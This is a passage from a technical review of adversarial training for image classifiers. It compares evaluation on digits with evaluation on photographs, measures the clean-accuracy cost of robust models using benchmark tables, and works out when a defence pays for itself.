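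Some of the evidence supports this. Training with FGSM alone fails against PGD on both digits and photographs, so a researcher who ran PGD on the digits could have skipped the experiment on photographs. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an FGSM-trained network had 99.9% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained the same way had 95.1% and 0.0%.

Suppose a researcher had tested the ten detectors on MNIST against perfect-knowledge attackers and kept only those that increased the required distance by at least half. Only kernel density estimation and dropout would have passed, and one of these was useless on photographs. Carlini and Wagner also tested five of the rejected methods on CIFAR-10, and none worked well there, so the researcher would have been right to reject those five.

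This success depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold. If the filter had required the distance to double, it would have rejected dropout, the most effective of the ten methods on CIFAR-10. A filter that used zero-knowledge attacks would have been worse. On MNIST, dropout detected 75% of these attacks, while adding an "adversarial" class detected 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, dropout detected 95%, but the extra class needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to detect 70%. Tests on digits can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order even when neither fails completely.

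A digit test can also reject a good method for reasons that have nothing to do with photographs:

- The network may be too small. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the smallest MNIST networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. Someone who tried only those would have discarded one of the few defences that have held up on CIFAR-10.
- The budget may be too large. A method that fails at ε = 0.3 may still work at 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack when the budget was small.
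- The method may need something digits lack. A purifier that relies on colour or natural texture has little to work with on MNIST, and the detector that reads a classifier's inner layers was built for a kind of network that researchers seldom use on digits.

A harmful side effect on digits may not appear on photographs. Mu and Gilmer noted that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted digits but raised it on corrupted photographs.

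Failure on digits is good evidence against a method only if the network was large enough to learn the task under attack, the method also failed at a smaller perturbation budget, and nothing in its design depends on photographs. Success on digits is much weaker evidence in a method's favour. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors originally evaluated only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways: the classifier was inaccurate, the detector missed even FGSM attacks, or the detector was weaker than the others in their study.

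If a method passes, SVHN is a sensible next test because it has the same task without the black and white pixels. A researcher who can use only one image set should skip the digits and use CIFAR-10, which has more published results to compare with.

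## Measuring the accuracy cost on photographs

Adversarial training works on photographs, but the resulting networks misclassify more unattacked photographs than undefended networks do. In July 2026 Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy with a benchmark called VanillaBench ("vanilla" meaning undefended), which supplies the accuracies of undefended networks that papers on defences usually omit.

### The gap on four tracks

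Bunzel started from RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. It tests its entries with AutoAttack and lists each one's clean accuracy, attacked accuracy, architecture and use of extra training data. The leaderboard has four tracks, each with its own image set, norm and budget. Bunzel took all 186 adversarially trained models on these tracks, published between 2018 and 2024, and calculated the clean-accuracy gap between each one and several undefended models. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

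| Track | Models | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Gap to same architecture | Gap to median model | Gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 | −11.41 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 | −7.11 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 | −24.34 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −9.48 | −17.88 |

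Every average gap is negative. At least three individual models beat an undefended model of the same or similar architecture, but by at most 0.40 points.

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, an accuracy loss of 7.6 points more than doubles the errors on clean images, because the undefended networks misclassify only about 5% of them. On ImageNet, a loss of 8.5 points increases errors by a little under half.

### Why the reference changes the answer

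On CIFAR-10, models defended against ℓ∞ attacks lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy compared with the same architecture undefended, and 12.0 points compared with the best undefended model. Most of the defended models are wide residual networks, which reach about 95% or 96% without a defence, while the best published model reaches 99.5%. So roughly 4.4 of the 12.0 points are lost to the older design rather than to adversarial training.

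Someone deciding whether to add adversarial training to a network they already use needs to know how much accuracy that network would lose. For someone who could deploy any available model, it is better to compare the defended model with the best undefended one, since that is the model they would give up. On ImageNet, the loss is 8.5 points by the first comparison and 17.9 by the second.

Bunzel took the best and median accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. The median is a poor reference for ImageNet because the listed accuracies range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models given only one or a few examples of each class. Comparing each defended model with the best undefended model available by the year the defended one was published hardly changes the result. The best CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020, before most of the defended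 models came out.

### Approximate matches and other faults

Not all the same-architecture figures compare identical designs. Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches, all on the CIFAR tracks, are approximate because nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the exact design. For example, a Wide ResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger Wide ResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.0 under ℓ2 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

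The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust model on that track, a Wide ResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its approximate match. The match would therefore have 95.34% clean accuracy, the figure VanillaBench lists for a Wide ResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy in the CIFAR-100 calculation by mistake. Measured against 80.75%, the robust model's gap would be 5.6 points. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from only ten models.

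Two other choices may make the cost look too small. For ImageNet, Bunzel used undefended networks trained with an older recipe, although a better one was available. About a quarter of the defended models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used extra training data, which the matched undefended models generally did not use.

Some figure captions also contradict the tables. In one caption, every defended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, which is higher than the best model in the tables. The tables' averages are consistent with each other, so they are the better figures to use.

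The averages also include many outdated models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ are 5.9 points below the best undefended model, about half the average gap for all 98. The most robust of them has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models are 13.1 points below the best undefended model.

### The cost on digits

VanillaBench has no MNIST track, but several papers compare the same network trained with and without the defence. Mądry and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) added SVHN in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. All the defended networks below were adversarially trained with PGD under ℓ∞.

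| Image set | Source | Budget | Clean, undefended (%) | Clean, defended (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Yang and colleagues | 0.1 | 99.20 | 99.31 | +0.1 |
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 | −0.4 |
| MNIST | Tsipras and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.31 | 97.37 | −1.9 |
| SVHN | Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.85 | 91.68 | −4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.2 | 87.3 | −7.9 |
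| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.81 | 83.51 | −10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tsipras and colleagues | 8/255 | 92.20 | 79.57 | −12.6 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy on scanned digits by less than two points, even at a budget of 0.3. The drop is larger on the photographed digits of SVHN, and larger still on CIFAR-10. Zhong's defended networks had almost the same accuracy under attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but here the drop in clean accuracy on SVHN is less than half of that on CIFAR-10.

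Tsipras and colleagues used the same MNIST architecture and training method as Mądry and colleagues, yet lost nearly five times as much accuracy. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two digit defences may therefore come from details of training. A loss of 1.9 points is not trivial on such an easy task, since it nearly quadruples the error rate, from 0.69% to 2.63%.

### A task where the cost is unavoidable

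Tsipras and colleagues argue that the cost may be a property of the task itself, which no improvement in training could remove. They proved this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, like the task that Tramèr and Boneh analysed. Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
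- Each of the other d features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is a small number.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the weak ones.

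An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature hardly changes, because its two values are 2 apart and the attacker can move it by at most 0.06. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

To do better than 95% on clean examples, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features against the strong one. If it is to be 99% accurate, it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of examples whose strong feature is misleading. Under attack, an example whose strong feature is correct looks just like one of those misleading examples from the other class. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least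 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p / (1 − p)

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data cannot raise it, because the proof applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. In Schmidt and colleagues' result, by contrast, enough data allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but it can't show that recognising photographs is one of them. For evidence from real images, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain correlation. As they included more of the weaker pixels in ordinary training, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment doesn't reliably measure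 the loss of accuracy. Its table lists the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy as 70.05% on clean test images and 74.65% under attack, which is probably a misprint.

### The reply that image classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues answer that classes overlap in the artificial task but not in real images. For every training and test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. They compared this distance with 2ε, because an attacker with budget ε can move two images at most that much closer together. The table uses their budgets.

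| Image set | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. MNIST would pass the separation test even at ε = 0.3, because its closest images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which is more than 2ε = 0.6.

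They then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r can raise the first distance to at most r and cannot lower the others below r, so the correct class is still at least as close as any other.

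This classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, but in practice only the training images are available. Schott and colleagues tested the practical equivalent, a nearest-neighbour classifier, on MNIST and found that its accuracy was only 22% under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite set of images do not guarantee robustness on all possible images, but they expect close pairs from different classes to be too rare to matter much for test accuracy.

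However, the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would probably pass the same distance test, even though the trade-off is certain for that task. The task has 10,000 noisy weak features, so two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Even a sample as large as MNIST would therefore appear widely separated compared with a budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues are right that the classes overlap in theory, because the noise has no upper limit, but a finite sample would not reveal the overlap.

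The MNIST distances are also a poor guide to digits that are missing from the set. Jacobsen and colleagues changed what people saw in at least 14 of 100 digits with perturbations of at most 0.3. If added to MNIST with their new labels, the altered digits would be much closer to the other class than 0.737.

The proof by Yang and colleagues shows that the images in these sets do not themselves force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the usual budgets, but it does not show that a network can learn to achieve both on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same distinction for a family of artificial tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. It warns that this does not mean a robust one can be learned.

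Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence from training itself. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, a difference of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 points for the undefended network. The defended network is large enough to fit the images, so nearly all of its lost accuracy comes from failing to generalise to new ones. Better training might recover some of that accuracy, but how much would remain lost is an open question, and neither proof settles it for photographs.

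### Data, network size and the training mix

Extra data, whether photographs or images made by a generative network, should help with generalisation. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists synthetic training data among the methods that have improved robustness. The average clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023, though larger networks and better training methods probably contributed too.

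More data doesn't necessarily narrow the accuracy gap, because it helps undefended networks too. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, apparently because the perturbed images served as additional examples. With more digits, the undefended network was more accurate than the defended one. Testing whether extra data narrows the gap therefore requires training the undefended network on the same data.

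Larger networks usually lose less accuracy when defended. A robust classifier must keep all the permitted versions of an image on the correct side of its decision boundary, and Mądry and colleagues point out that this requires a more complicated boundary. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a small and a large network at 8/255. The larger network reduced the accuracy gap from 11.0 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 19.8 to 18.1 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it increased the gap from 8.9 to 10.0 points, because the undefended network improved more than the defended one.

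On MNIST, a larger network can eliminate the loss of clean accuracy, at least for small perturbations. Yang and colleagues trained two networks with a strong setting of TRADES at ε = 0.1. The smaller one lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy, while the larger one gained 0.1 points.

Adding dropout during training raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, with clean accuracy rising from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under PGD from 46.63% to 49.01%. The PGD attack took only ten steps, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

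A simpler method is to leave some training images unperturbed. Tsipras and colleagues compared full adversarial training with training on half clean and half perturbed images.

| Image set and budget | Clean, all perturbed (%) | Clean, half perturbed (%) | Attacked, all perturbed (%) | Attacked, half perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37 | 99.17 | 89.92 | 89.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 41.93 | 37.56 |

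On MNIST, the method recovers nearly all the accuracy lost on clean images and lowers accuracy under attack by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy on clean images by 5.2 points but lowers it under attack by 4.4. A researcher who tested the method only on digits would probably overrate it.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

MixedNUTS combines two finished networks without training either of them again. One is an ordinary, accurate network and the other is robust. For each class, the combined probability is

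(1 − α) × (ordinary network's probability) + α × (robust network's probability)

where α is between 0.5 and 1. Bai and colleagues first set the ordinary network's probability to 1 for its chosen class and 0 for all the others. It can then overrule the robust network only when the robust network is unsure, meaning that the gap between its two highest probabilities is below (1 − α)/α.

Suppose α = 0.6, so this limit is 0.67. The ordinary network predicts "cat", while the robust one gives 0.8 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cat". The combined probabilities are 0.48 for "dog" and 0.46 for "cat", so the combined prediction is "dog". If the robust network had given 0.7 to "dog" and 0.2 to "cat", the combined probabilities would have been 0.42 and 0.52, and the prediction would have been "cat".

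This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack. On clean images, the ordinary network can correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the ordinary network is usually wrong, but it rarely overrides the robust network when the latter is correct and confident. Bai and colleagues strengthen the effect with a formula that raises high confidence and lowers low confidence. The formula has only three parameters, which a laptop can find within ten seconds once an attack on the robust network has generated the necessary examples.

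On CIFAR-100, the combination's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its accuracy under attack was only 0.87 points lower. Of the 98 entries on VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, it has the smallest gap to the best undefended model, 4.27 points. Setting the ordinary network's output to 0 or 1 removes its gradient, which could have weakened AutoAttack, so Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that work around the missing gradient. The method requires running two networks on every image.

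### Training across several budgets

Much of the loss of accuracy on clean images comes from training against large perturbations. When Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets (ε) of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 95.09% to 93.09%, 91.11%, 88.51% and 84.07%. In September 2026 they proposed a single network that adapts to the budget. It receives ε as an extra input, and a small additional network uses ε to rescale and shift the values inside the main one. During training, they pick a budget at random for each image, choosing zero more often than the others. These additions increase the parameter count by only 4.6%.

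The table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, in percent.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| PGD training at random budgets | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| Adaptive network, given the true budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
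| Adaptive network, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| Adaptive network, always given 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |

When the network receives the true budget, the defence appears to lower clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. But a user would not know the budget of a real attack, and Hou and Liu leave estimating it to future work. A cautious user would have to enter 8/255 for every image, which lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points, to 87.44%. A user who enters 0 keeps the high clean accuracy but gets only 11.68% accuracy under an attack at 8/255.

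At 8/255, the adaptive network's accuracy falls from 45.16% under PGD to 25.28% under AutoAttack, below the 31.29% of the network trained at 8/255 in the ordinary way. Hou and Liu's table contradicts their claim that their network matches or beats the best ordinary one at every budget and under every attack. An ordinary network trained at 4/255 also beats the cautious setting on both measures, with 88.51% clean accuracy and 26.78% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

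### When the defence pays for itself

Whether a given cost is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. The imaginary CIFAR-10 defence from the sample report, which loses 8 points on clean images and gains 46 under attack, pays off once about 15% of images are attacked. The same calculation works for any defence. If q is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and all errors do equal harm, the defence pays off when

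q > cost / (cost + gain)

The accuracy cost of a defence is the accuracy it loses on clean images, and its benefit is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. On digits, a defence that lowers clean accuracy from 99.2% to 98.8% and raises attacked accuracy from zero to 89% breaks even when slightly fewer than one image in 200 is attacked.

The next table applies the formula to the averages in VanillaBench, on the assumption that an undefended model gets no attacked images right.

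| Track and reference | Cost (points) | Gain (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, same architecture | 3.5 | 76.4 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, same architecture | 7.6 | 53.4 | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, best model | 12.0 | 53.4 | 18.3% |
| ImageNet, same architecture | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15.4% |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.9 | 46.7 | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-100, exact matches only | 14.0 | 32.1 | 30.3% |

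These attack rates would be very high for most systems. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Nearly all the street signs it encounters are unaltered, so its designer may be tempted to leave out the defence.

If an error on an attacked image does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the gain counts k times:

q > cost / (cost + k × gain)

The danger of a car misreading an altered stop sign might justify a very large k, which would make the threshold very low. If attacked errors are only a tenth as harmful as ordinary ones, the threshold for the average ImageNet model, compared with a model of the same architecture, rises from 15.4% to 65%.

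The same reasoning applies when comparing two defences. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of accuracy on clean images over the best single robust model and loses 0.87 points on attacked images, so it is the better choice unless more than 90% of the images are attacked.

The break-even share is probably too low, because attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a better attack cut the average ImageNet model's accuracy from 46.7% to 35%, the break-even share would rise from 15.4% to 19.6%. The attack rate may also depend on whether the operator uses a defence, since people have more reason to attack a system they know is undefended. An operator who has seen few attacks should therefore repeat the calculation with a higher q before deciding against a defence.
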